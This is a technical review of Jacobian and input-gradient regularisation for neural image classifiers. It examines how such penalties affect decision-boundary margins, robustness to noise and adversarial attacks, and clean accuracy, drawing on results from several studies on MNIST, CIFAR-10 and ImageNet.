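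In two experiments, random projections worked about as well as the exact Jacobian penalty. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with the exact penalty and with random projections using either one or three vectors per image. Over five runs, test accuracy and the norm of J on test images were almost the same for all three methods. Varga and colleagues trained on 2,000 MNIST images and got 97.79% test accuracy with the random projection and 97.76% with the exact penalty, a difference well within the noise. Both comparisons involved only ten classes.

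### What it costs

Hoffman and colleagues found that training the MNIST network with one random vector on one graphics processor took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest factor they saw was about 2, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* describes the overhead of the same kind of estimate as virtually negligible, but these timings do not support that for image classifiers. With this estimate, the number of backward passes no longer grows with the number of classes.

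Hoffman and colleagues also derived a formula for the exact gradient of the penalty in fully connected networks, which doesn't use random vectors. For each layer, it multiplies the Jacobians of all the other layers. They offered the formula for others to build into software, but used the random projection in their own experiments.

### Penalising the gradient of the loss instead

The loss is a single number, so computing its gradient with respect to the input takes one backward pass and has no sampling error. For the cross-entropy loss ℓ, this gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where the vector of prediction errors p − y replaces the random vector v. The errors add up to zero, so sensitivity that all the logits share doesn't affect the gradient penalty, which is an advantage over the Frobenius norm.

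The drawback is that the errors are tiny when the network is confident and correct. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and the gradient of the difference between the two logits has length 10. The errors are −0.01 and 0.01, so the loss gradient has length 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, even though the Frobenius norm of J is at least 7.1. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.01, the loss gradient would have length 9.9.

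The two penalties therefore pull the size of the logits in opposite directions once an example is well classified. The table rescales the logits of the two-input classifier at the point (3, 1), where the margin is 1.6 throughout:

| Logit gap | Length of the loss gradient | Frobenius norm of J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 3.54 |

When the correct class's logit exceeds the other logit by more than about 1.3, scaling up the logits lowers the loss-gradient penalty, whereas the Jacobian penalty always falls when the logits are scaled down. Misclassified examples limit the growth of the logits because larger logits increase the size of their loss gradients, but this limit disappears once the network fits all its training data.

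Varga and colleagues found the loss-gradient penalty harder to tune. They attribute this to the penalty vanishing as the network fits the data. It stops having any effect if it vanishes too early, but interferes with learning if it vanishes too late. With 2,000 MNIST images, the best strength was 50 for the loss-gradient penalty and 0.03 for the random projection of J.

There is still a good argument for the loss gradient, because it is closer to what an adversary exploits. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, consider an adversary who moves the input a distance r to raise the loss and pays a cost of r²/(2δ) for doing so. Let G be the length of the loss gradient at x, and suppose the loss curves upwards by at most H. The adversary's gain after paying the cost is then at most

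$$Gr + \tfrac12 Hr^2 - \frac{r^2}{2\delta} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta H}\cdot\frac{G^2}{2}, \qquad \text{if } \delta H < 1.$$

The right-hand side is a loss-gradient penalty with λ = δ/(1 − δH), so minimising the penalised loss also minimises an upper bound on what this adversary can achieve. The argument requires a smooth network, but the experiments used ReLU networks.

Finlay and Oberman also avoided double backpropagation, which they considered too slow for large networks. Their method finds the direction d of the loss gradient with one backward pass, treats d as fixed, and takes a small step h along it. The penalty is the squared rate at which the loss changed,

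$$\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2,$$

and ordinary backpropagation is enough to differentiate it. They report that this was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST and 50% faster on CIFAR-10. Training a CIFAR-10 network took a little over 5 hours with the penalty, about 2 hours without it, and 11 to 12 hours with adversarial training. Double backpropagation is not out of reach for larger problems, however, since Hoffman and colleagues used it to train ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

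The finite step has the side benefit of discouraging curvature, because if the loss curves upwards along d, the measured change is larger than the gradient alone would give. The step was only 0.01, so a kink further away, such as the one at distance 0.5 in the earlier one-input example, would not affect the measured change.

### Noise as an implicit penalty

A network can also get a Jacobian penalty without anyone computing a Jacobian. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that adding a little random noise to the training inputs has roughly the same effect, and Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, restate the result for squared error. Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input component. To first order, the output becomes f(x) + Jε, and the squared error becomes

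$$\|f(x)-y\|^2 + 2\,(f(x)-y)\cdot J\varepsilon + \|J\varepsilon\|^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. The last term averages to σ²‖J‖², by the same argument as for a random vector on the input side. Training on noisy inputs therefore minimises, on average, the usual error plus a Jacobian penalty. For the two-input classifier, noise with σ = 0.1 would add a penalty of 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125.

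The first-order expansion omits one term of the same size, σ² times the product of the prediction error and the function's curvature. Bauer and Müller derive this term for their own method, which adds the same noise to the input and the target. The term is zero in a ReLU network if the noisy input stays within the same linear piece, and in their setting it becomes negligible as the training error approaches zero.

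Adding noise to the input gives only a crude estimate of the penalty. The middle term is random and proportional to σ, while the penalty is proportional to σ², so the middle term can be much larger in any single training step. Walker and colleagues remove it by penalising the squared difference between the network's outputs on noisy and clean inputs, ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖²/σ², whose average tends to ‖J‖² as the noise shrinks.

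With noise of a finite size, this comparison also depends on the network's behaviour beyond the current linear piece. In the one-input example with the kink, noise with σ = 0.25 would push about 2% of the copies past the kink into the steep part. Those copies would also give the offsets a gradient, because the position of the kink affects the change in output. The exact Jacobian penalty at the training point is unaffected by the steep part and gives the offsets no gradient.

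#### Noise with cross-entropy

Bishop's formula is for squared error, and cross-entropy changes it a good deal. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive a general version, in which the curvature of the loss weights the rows of J. With two classes, noise on the input adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|J_1-J_2\|^2$$

to the loss, where p is the probability of the correct class. The weight p(1 − p) is largest when the network is undecided. In the table, the gradient of the logit difference always has length 10, and J has the smallest Frobenius norm that allows it. All three columns leave out the factors that set the strength of the penalty:

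| Probability of the correct class | Jacobian penalty | Input noise | Loss-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.99 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When a classifier is trained with cross-entropy, noise only partly replaces a Jacobian penalty, because the effect of the noise fades on examples the classifier predicts with high confidence, though more slowly than the effect of the loss-gradient penalty.

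Finlay and Oberman describe training with noise as equivalent to penalising the squared loss gradient. According to these formulas, the two agree on average only if the network's probabilities are accurate. For example, when it gives a probability of 0.99, it would have to be correct 99 times in 100. The average of the last column would then be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 98, which is 0.99, the same as for noise. A network that classifies every training example correctly does not meet this condition, and the loss gradient then gives a much weaker penalty than noise does.

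#### Noise inside the network

Camuto and colleagues mainly studied noise added to the hidden layers as well as the input. Let J_k be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the outputs of layer k, with J_0 = J for the input. With squared error, multiplied by ½ as in their paper, noise of standard deviation σ_k in each layer adds approximately

$$\frac12\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\|J_k\|_F^2 .$$

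The sum contains the ordinary Jacobian penalty and one more penalty for each noisy hidden layer. By the chain rule, the slope of the first layer affects only J_0, while the slope of the third affects J_0, J_1 and J_2. Noise therefore constrains the later layers most. Camuto and colleagues found that the norm of the active weights fell from layer to layer towards the output in six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise, but not in those trained without it.

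To check the approximation, they trained networks on SVHN with the cross-entropy version of this penalty in place of the noise. The test loss followed a similar path during training with the penalty as with the noise. They also measured the terms that the formula leaves out, which were smaller than the penalty at the start of training and during the first 100 steps. Their theory links the penalty to smoother functions with larger classification margins.

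Unlike the full Jacobian penalty, the extra terms depend on how a network divides its weights between layers. In a·relu(wx), the derivative with respect to the input is aw, but the derivative with respect to the hidden unit's output is a. With noise of size 1 in both places, the sum of squares is 2 for (w, a) = (1, 1) and 1.01 for (10, 0.1), although both compute the same function. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by making its hidden signal larger relative to the noise, which is the opposite of what weight decay favours. Noise proportional to each unit's output, a variant that Camuto and colleagues also describe, prevents this because the noise grows with the signal.

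#### Noise and Jacobians in physical models

Researchers who model physical systems have recently studied the link between altered training inputs and Jacobian penalties. Their networks predict how a system will change over many steps, with each prediction feeding into the next, so J governs how quickly an early error grows. Training through many steps at once controls this growth but requires a lot of computation. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, expand the error after two steps and show that cheaper methods each address part of it. A Jacobian penalty limits how far errors spread, while training on points interpolated between observations makes the learned Jacobian match that of the real system along its path, without limiting its size. A classifier has no such true Jacobian to match, so only the argument for a small Jacobian applies to classification.

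## Does the penalty enlarge decision cells in practice?

A Jacobian penalty lowers J at the training inputs, but that does not show that the decision boundaries have moved. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the penalty does push the boundaries away from the data, whereas L2 regularisation smooths them without necessarily enlarging the cells. Their evidence is pictures of decision cells, Jacobian norms, and tests with noise and adversarial attacks.

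### Slices through input space

Hoffman and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the 784-dimensional MNIST input space. Each slice was a random plane through a randomly chosen test image. Every point in the plane is an input that the network can classify. They coloured each point by its predicted class, shaded it by the highest softmax probability, and drew a circle around the test image to mark the distance to the nearest boundary in the plane.

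The network was a modernised version of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Without regularisation, its cells had ragged edges. With an L2 penalty, the edges were smoother, but the cells were not reliably larger. With the Jacobian penalty, the boundaries lay farther from the test image. An appendix has similar pictures for other test images and training runs.

A random plane makes margins look much larger than they are. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance 1. A unit vector pointing straight at it, projected onto a random plane in 784 dimensions, typically has a length of about √(2/784) ≈ 0.05, so the boundary is about 20 away within the plane. The circles therefore mostly show how far a cell extends in typical directions, and are a poor measure of the input margin.

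Hoffman and colleagues also drew planes that include adversarial directions, each passing through a test image and two FGSM examples. One example was generated for a network with L2 and dropout, the other for a network that also had a Jacobian penalty and adversarial training. The examples that fooled the first network did not fool the second. These planes are more informative about the margin, but they cannot show how much the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training each contributed to the difference.

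The slices cover only a few of the 10,000 test images, so they illustrate the claim that cells grow but can't show that cells grow on average.

### Norms and accuracies

The averages in the next table come from five training runs, with the norms measured on test images. The CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with ReLU activations. In every case, the L2 coefficient was 0.0005, the dropout rate was 0.5 and the Jacobian coefficient λ was 0.01.

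| Regularisation | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm of J | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| L2 | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The Jacobian penalty cut the Jacobian norm about 30-fold on both datasets. It did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but reduced it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. L2 regularisation cut the norm 7-fold on MNIST and 4-fold on CIFAR-10, and slightly raised accuracy on both. Dropout gave the best CIFAR-10 accuracy and also the largest norm, so lower sensitivity does not always mean higher accuracy.

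The Jacobian penalty can shrink the logits as well as the Jacobian norms, so the MNIST norms alone do not show that the margins grew, although Hoffman and colleagues interpret them that way. By the linear estimate, the penalty gave wider margins than L2 on MNIST only if its logit gaps were more than about a quarter as large as those under L2. On CIFAR-10, where the norms differ by a factor of 7.4, the gaps would need to be more than about a seventh as large. Both conditions may well hold, but Hoffman and colleagues do not report the logit gaps needed to check them.

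They also trained with only 30 images per class. On MNIST, accuracy was 90.4% without regularisation, 91.2% with L2, 91.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 92.7% with L2, dropout and the Jacobian penalty combined. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 26.6% both without regularisation and with L2, 30.0% with the Jacobian penalty, 31.4% with dropout and 33.4% with all three combined.

In another test, networks trained on MNIST classified digits from USPS, a separate set of handwritten digits. L2 improved accuracy more than the Jacobian penalty did. Accuracy was 80.4% without regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 83.3% with L2 and 85.7% with all the regularisers combined. The Jacobian penalty's gain over no regularisation was within the margin of error.

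### Noise

The white-noise test is the only robustness test in Hoffman and colleagues' study that compares the Jacobian penalty alone with L2 alone. They added Gaussian noise to the images and clipped the results to the permitted brightness range. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty protected accuracy better than L2 or dropout did, and they report the same result on CIFAR-10.

The MNIST comparison was unequal because Hoffman and colleagues took the L2 coefficient from reference implementations but chose λ partly for its performance under white noise. Some of the advantage may come from that tuning. They carried both coefficients over to CIFAR-10 unchanged, so tuning on that dataset cannot explain the advantage there. But they tested only one L2 value on each dataset, so their results don't show what a stronger L2 penalty would have done.

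Robustness to noise is also only loosely related to the input margin. For a flat boundary at distance m, noise of standard deviation σ per pixel crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 1 and σ = 0.5, this probability is 2.3%, although the noise vector has a typical length of 14 on an MNIST image. Noise that long takes the input far beyond the region where J at the original image describes the network's behaviour.

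### Attacks

For the attack tests, Hoffman and colleagues took 1,000 test images and recorded the length of the shortest perturbation that each attack found for each image. The share of images with a perturbation shorter than a given distance estimates how the input margins are distributed. Carlini-Wagner found the shortest perturbations, followed by PGD, FGSM and white noise. Hoffman and colleagues warn that FGSM and PGD can be misleading about where the closest boundary lies, so the Carlini-Wagner results are the study's best evidence about margins.

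Adding the Jacobian penalty increased the distance the Carlini-Wagner attack had to move inputs to change their predicted class, on MNIST and on two CIFAR-10 networks, one of them a ResNet-18. Larger values of λ generally increased this distance further, with varying loss of clean accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues report that one can typically double the distance without losing much accuracy.

The rescaling objection does not apply to this evidence, because shrinking the logits does not change how far an attack has to move an image. The distances are still only upper bounds on the margins, and some may be too high. On ResNet-18, Carlini-Wagner failed to fool the network on some images, and Hoffman and colleagues had not tuned the attack carefully enough to rule out success with a better search. Against PGD, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results on CIFAR-10 for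 large perturbations.

However, every network in these attack tests already had an L2 penalty, and all but ResNet-18 also had dropout. The tests show that a Jacobian penalty widens margins when added to L2 regularisation, but unlike the white-noise test, they do not compare the two penalties on their own.

Hoffman and colleagues also report that the Jacobian penalty beat adversarial training on MNIST. However, their adversarial training used FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 of the brightness range, while the PGD test allowed changes of 32/255, about twelve times as much. There is little reason to expect training on such small perturbations to protect a network against the larger ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training at realistic strengths, but this limitation doesn't affect the comparison with L2.

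Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the Jacobian penalty, using λ between 0.0001 and 0.001, and compared it with a network that had only weight decay. The penalty made the network more robust to PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but not visibly more robust to white noise. They suggest that the network was already robust to noise.

If the boundary were flat, doubling the margin would also double the noise a network tolerates. The ImageNet result therefore suggests that the penalty moved the closest boundaries without enlarging the cells equally in all directions. This result comes from a single training run, so its details are weak evidence.

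### Independent estimates of the distance

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) measured distances to the decision boundary with DeepFool. This attack treats the boundaries around an image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats the step until the prediction changes. They divided each perturbation's length by the length of the image vector and averaged the results.

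Unlike Hoffman and colleagues, they first trained each network normally and then continued training with a penalty on the square root of the summed squared Jacobian entries. The two groups' values of λ are therefore not comparable.

| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
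| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty raised the average distance by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the distance rose by a factor of 2.5, from 0.61% to 1.55%, while accuracy fell from 59.64% to 59.20%. These results, obtained with a different attack and different networks, agree well with Hoffman and colleagues' claim of a doubling.

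Comparisons of distance should account for accuracy. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the boundary moved closer to both training and test images during ordinary training. Average distance and accuracy had a strong negative correlation, so a network can increase its average distance by fitting the data less well. This cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, where the network with the Jacobian penalty was slightly more accurate than the undefended one, but it may explain a little of the gain on MNIST.

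The settings partly explain why the Jacobian penalty looks clearly better on MNIST in the table than the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts only on differences between the rows of J. The cross-Lipschitz figures come from a network trained with the penalty throughout. When Jakubovitz and Giryes instead applied it after normal training, as they did with the Jacobian penalty, it reached a distance of 30.0% with an accuracy of 98.91%. A weaker Jacobian penalty gave 26.3% at a similar accuracy, 98.97%. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty still did better at similar accuracy.

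#### When a stronger penalty stops helping

The gains levelled off as λ grew. On MNIST, the distance peaked at 34.2% with λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 it was 33.5%, but accuracy had fallen to 95.24%. On CIFAR-10, the distance peaked at 4.83%, four times the undefended value, with an accuracy of 86.30%. A stronger penalty lowered both the distance and the accuracy.

One would expect such a limit if a strong penalty mostly shrinks the logits. Walker and colleagues argue that forcing J to zero makes a piecewise linear network constant inside each tile, so it can no longer fit the data. They confirmed in experiments that performance collapses.

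Jakubovitz and Giryes also report Jacobian norms for MNIST. The average norm fell from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, while the distance grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the linear estimate were exact, the logit gaps would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, and most of the fall in the norm would have come from rescaling the logits.

However, the printed norms are puzzlingly small. An MNIST image has a typical length of about 9.4, so a distance of 20.7% is about 1.9. With a norm of 0.14, the linear estimate gives a gap of at most about 0.4, which is far too small for a network trained with cross-entropy to 99% accuracy. The norms may be on a different scale, or may describe the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. The factor of 2.7 is therefore only a rough guess, though the distances do not depend on it.

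#### Earlier layers and curvature

Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer worked less well. On MNIST, a penalty on the last hidden layer gave a distance of 28.2%, and a penalty one layer further back gave 23.2%, barely more than with no defence. These results support penalising the whole function because, as Jakubovitz and Giryes explain, the layers after the penalised one can compensate for the penalty.

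They also argue that the penalty makes the boundaries less positively curved. Earlier work had linked lower positive curvature to robustness against a single perturbation that fools a network on many images. They approximate the second derivatives of each logit by products of its first derivatives. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside every tile, so this approximation can't hold there. The measured distances are much better evidence for the penalty than this argument is.

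Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty did better than the loss-gradient penalty, the cross-Lipschitz penalty and adversarial training. Under an attack that changes only a few pixels by large amounts, it did best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes note that their penalty is designed for Euclidean distance, which that attack does not minimise. They did not test weight decay, so their experiments cannot show whether it or the Jacobian penalty widens margins more.

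### Weight decay at other strengths

Hoffman and colleagues' single L2 value matters because stronger weight decay can move boundaries too. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain how this works in a linear classifier. Let d be a training point's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side. The two-class cross-entropy is then

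$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\|w\|d}\right) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac12\|w\|\,d \quad\text{when } \|w\|\,d \text{ is small}.$$

With small weights, nearly every point influences the boundary equally, and training maximises the average distance between the points and the boundary. With large weights, only misclassified points have much influence, and training tilts the boundary to fit them, even if this brings it close to the rest of the data. On pairs of MNIST digits, support vector machines with strong regularisation had the largest average distances, and those with weak regularisation had the lowest training error. Test error was lowest at intermediate regularisation strengths.

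Tanay and Griffin found a similar effect in a LeNet trained on MNIST. Weight decay of 0.1 gave larger adversarial distances and a lower test error than 0.0001. Hoffman and colleagues used 0.0005, which is close to the weaker setting if the coefficients follow similar conventions. Their pictures may therefore show what mild L2 regularisation does to decision cells, and a stronger penalty might have produced larger cells.

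In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) criticise earlier studies for dismissing weight decay after testing only small amounts of it. They report that, for a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens, a stronger L2 penalty cut the error under an FGSM attack of size 0.25 from 99% to 59%. They also initialised the weights with the difference between the average three and the average seven. The error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. L2 should work best on a linear model, so a gain this large may not carry over to deep networks.

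More weight decay is not always better. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied it from zero to 0.005 in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The best value was 0.0005, which Hoffman and colleagues also used. Without decay, robust accuracy was about 5 points lower. Hoffman and colleagues' choice was a reasonable default, but comparing the best L2 network with the best Jacobian network requires testing a range of values.

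#### A comparison with several strengths

Hein and Andriushchenko ran such a comparison with their cross-Lipschitz penalty. They tried four strengths of each penalty and two learning rates on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They bounded each margin from above with an attack that ended exactly on the decision boundary, and from below with the guaranteed radius from their theorem.

On MNIST, an attack had to move images farther to change the prediction under the cross-Lipschitz penalty than under weight decay. The guaranteed distances were also larger, and test error was similar or better. In one example, the required distance for an image of a 1 was 2.6 with the penalty, compared with 1.2 under weight decay and 1.1 under dropout. The altered image for the cross-Lipschitz network looked like something between a 1 and an 8, while the other two still looked like a 1.

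On CIFAR-10, the cross-Lipschitz penalty did well on test error and attack distance for these small networks when Hein and Andriushchenko augmented the training images, for example by rotating and cropping them, but its guarantees were no better than those of the other methods. On German traffic signs, its attack distances were larger than weight decay's and similar to dropout's, but dropout classified clean images much more accurately.

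They also trained deep residual networks on CIFAR-10, again with four strengths of each penalty in the runs without data augmentation. Attack distances were two to three times larger with the cross-Lipschitz penalty than with weight decay or dropout, but test error was slightly higher. They could not compute guarantees for these networks, so the attack distances give only upper limits on the margins. This is still the best evidence that penalising input derivatives widens margins more than weight decay does, because the weight-decay strength was chosen from several values.

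#### Recent comparisons

In *GrokAlign*, the closest recent comparison, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured robust accuracy instead of margins. They trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, once with weight decay and once with a Jacobian penalty, setting both coefficients to 0.001. They then ran AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Robust accuracy declined during training with weight decay alone and improved with the Jacobian penalty.

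The weight decay in this experiment was extremely weak. The optimiser was AdamW, which in its usual implementation multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate, both 0.001 here. Decay then shrinks the weights by one part in a million per step, or about 3.5% over all 36,000 steps. The experiment is therefore a good test of the Jacobian penalty against almost no regularisation, but not against weight decay.

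A second experiment in the same paper used much stronger weight decay. The learning rate and decay coefficient were both 0.1, so decay would shrink the weights by about 1% per step if nothing opposed it. The inputs had 40,000 components, of which only the first two determined the class, and Walker and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to the rest. Weight decay this strong eventually made the network robust by itself, but the Jacobian grew early in training and the network became robust only when it shrank later. Adding a Jacobian penalty made the network robust much sooner.

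## What does the penalty do to accuracy on clean data?

A wide margin could also improve accuracy on unseen data. If a test image lies close to a training image of the same class, and the training image has a wide margin, both lie in the same decision cell and the classifier labels both correctly. With wider margins, this also holds for test images farther from any training image.

### From margins to test error

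Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turn this idea into a bound. They consider a classifier that gets every training point right with an input margin of more than γ. They divide the input space into pieces at most γ across, then split each piece by class label. A test point in the same piece as a training point has the same label and is at most γ away from it, so the classifier gets the test point right too. Errors on new data can occur only in pieces that contain no training point.

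If there are K pieces and m training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the test data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{generalisation gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on training data and on new data.

Sokolić and colleagues work out how K depends on the margin. They assume that images vary in only k independent ways, so that they lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the much larger pixel space. Covering the surface with balls of radius ρ then takes at most (C/ρ)^k balls, where C reflects the size of the surface. Balls of radius γ/2 are γ across, so with N classes K is at most N(2C/γ)^k. Leaving out the small term with δ,

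$$\text{generalisation gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\cdot N\,(2C/\gamma)^k}{m}},$$

which is proportional to γ^(−k/2)/√m. With k = 10, halving the margin multiplies the bound by 32, and it would take 1,024 times as many training examples to undo the damage.

This formula does not include the network's depth or width. Sokolić and colleagues contrast it with an earlier bound that doubles with every added layer, even if the product of the layers' Frobenius norms stays fixed. In their MNIST experiment with normalised weights, deeper and wider networks were more accurate on test images, so bounds that grow with size were too pessimistic.

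### Why the bound explains little

The new bound is also very pessimistic. Suppose there are ten classes, k is 10, m is 50,000, and C is the radius at which a single ball covers all the data. Even a margin as wide as C gives a bound of 0.53, which would allow test accuracy to be 53 percentage points below training accuracy. A margin of C/2 gives a bound of 17, although no generalisation gap can exceed 1.

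According to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), Xu and Mannor themselves called the dependence on the number of pieces a disadvantage. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) calls bounds of this kind "generally not tight" for the same reason. The 2022 paper derives a bound that depends only on the training samples and is exponentially smaller in its simulations.

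The margin γ also has to hold at every training point, so a single image close to a boundary can make the bound useless. The bound does not use the average distance to the boundary, which is what most experiments report. As shown earlier, the margin guarantee that Sokolić and colleagues insert into the bound is twice as large as it should be. With k = 10, this makes their bound on the generalisation gap 32 times too small.

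An upper bound also gives no reason to expect narrow margins to do harm. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well without coming from a robust learning algorithm. Ordinary image classifiers, for example, are accurate on test images despite their tiny margins. Xu and Mannor proved that a weaker kind of robustness is necessary for generalisation, but it does not require a margin around every training point.

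### Gains when data is scarce

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Sokolić and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with either weight decay or a Jacobian penalty, and a larger network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty.

| Dataset and baseline | Training images | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
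| MNIST, weight decay | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST, weight decay | 5,000 | 97.59% | 98.20% |
| MNIST, weight decay | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 10,000 | 76.35% | 80.57% |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |

On MNIST, the penalty's accuracy gain shrinks from 2 percentage points with 1,000 training images to a quarter of a point with 50,000, mostly because there are fewer errors left to remove. The penalty eliminated about a third of the errors with 1,000 images and 28% with 50,000. In fully connected networks, the Jacobian penalty also gave higher accuracy than weight decay in every comparison. Sokolić and colleagues chose the strengths of both methods for these networks on separate validation data. One such network was as accurate with the Jacobian penalty and 20,000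 MNIST images as with weight decay and 50,000.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker because it leaves out weight decay. Sokolić and colleagues thought weight decay did not apply to normalised layers, but Zhang and colleagues later found that it raised a normalised network's accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-100. Weight decay might therefore have achieved some of the Jacobian penalty's gain with less computation.

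Guo and Zhang conclude that wide margins benefit deep networks, citing the bound and these accuracy gains, but the experiments don't quite establish that. Sokolić and colleagues did not measure how far the boundaries moved in these runs. They also penalised the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, which a network can reduce at correctly classified points by enlarging its logits.

Varga and colleagues penalised the logits instead, using random projections. They trained on 2,000 MNIST images and averaged ten runs, each with a different sample of images:

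| Regularisation | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient penalty | 97.25% | 97.40% |
| Jacobian penalty | 97.69% | 97.73% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 97.95% | 97.92% |

Both gradient penalties improved accuracy more than weight decay did, and adding weight decay to them made almost no difference. Varga and colleagues tried only one strength of weight decay here, though they had tuned it for the baseline.

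With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Jacobian penalty raised the accuracy of a residual network from 55.6% to 59.2%, and the loss-gradient penalty to 57.5%. A confidence penalty, which discourages probabilities close to 1 and uses no input derivatives, reached 58.3%. So a large part of the Jacobian penalty's gain may come from keeping the logits small, which does not require moving the boundaries away from the data.

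Scarce data does not guarantee a gain, however. The layer-wise penalty in *DREG* led the average of the other methods by 0.42 points with 7,000 correctly labelled MNIST images, but had no lead on a set of 5,600 reviews.

The covering argument also assumes that test images resemble training images. Sokolić and colleagues tested this with depth images of hand gestures. With 50,000 training images and weight decay, accuracy was 97.2% for people in the training set but only 45.1% for new people. The Jacobian penalty raised accuracy for new people to 46.8%, a small gain compared with the gap between the two groups.

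### What data augmentation changes

Sokolić and colleagues tested how the penalty interacts with data augmentation (random cropping and colour changes) by training ResNet-18 on reduced-size ImageNet pictures. They used their per-layer penalty, which takes less compute than the full penalty. It made each training step 1.6 times as long, whereas the full penalty had made each step 10 times as long on MNIST.

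| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or augmentation | 89.82% | 28.29% |
| Penalty | 59.52% | 35.69% |
| Augmentation | 59.89% | 46.75% |
| Penalty and augmentation | 59.54% | 47.51% |

Without augmentation, the penalty cut the generalisation gap from 61.5 to 23.8 points. Only 7.4 points of that reduction came from higher test accuracy, and the rest, about four fifths, came from lower training accuracy. A small gap is a poor goal in itself, because even a classifier that gives every image the same label has almost no gap.

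Augmentation alone raised test accuracy by 18.5 points, and the penalty then added only 0.8. One likely reason is that augmentation supplies information about the task. Shifting a picture by a few pixels can move it a long way in Euclidean distance without changing what it shows, and augmented training teaches the network to ignore such shifts. A Jacobian penalty discourages sensitivity to changes in every direction, but only close to the original image. The experiment used the per-layer penalty, so it does not show how much the full penalty would have added.

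Varga and colleagues tested their penalties on all of CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, using one run at each of seven strengths. The baseline accuracy was 93.71%. The Jacobian penalty gave 93.74% at its weakest setting and did worse than the baseline at all the others. The loss-gradient penalty beat the baseline at six of the seven strengths and reached 94.14%. Single runs are noisy, but such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

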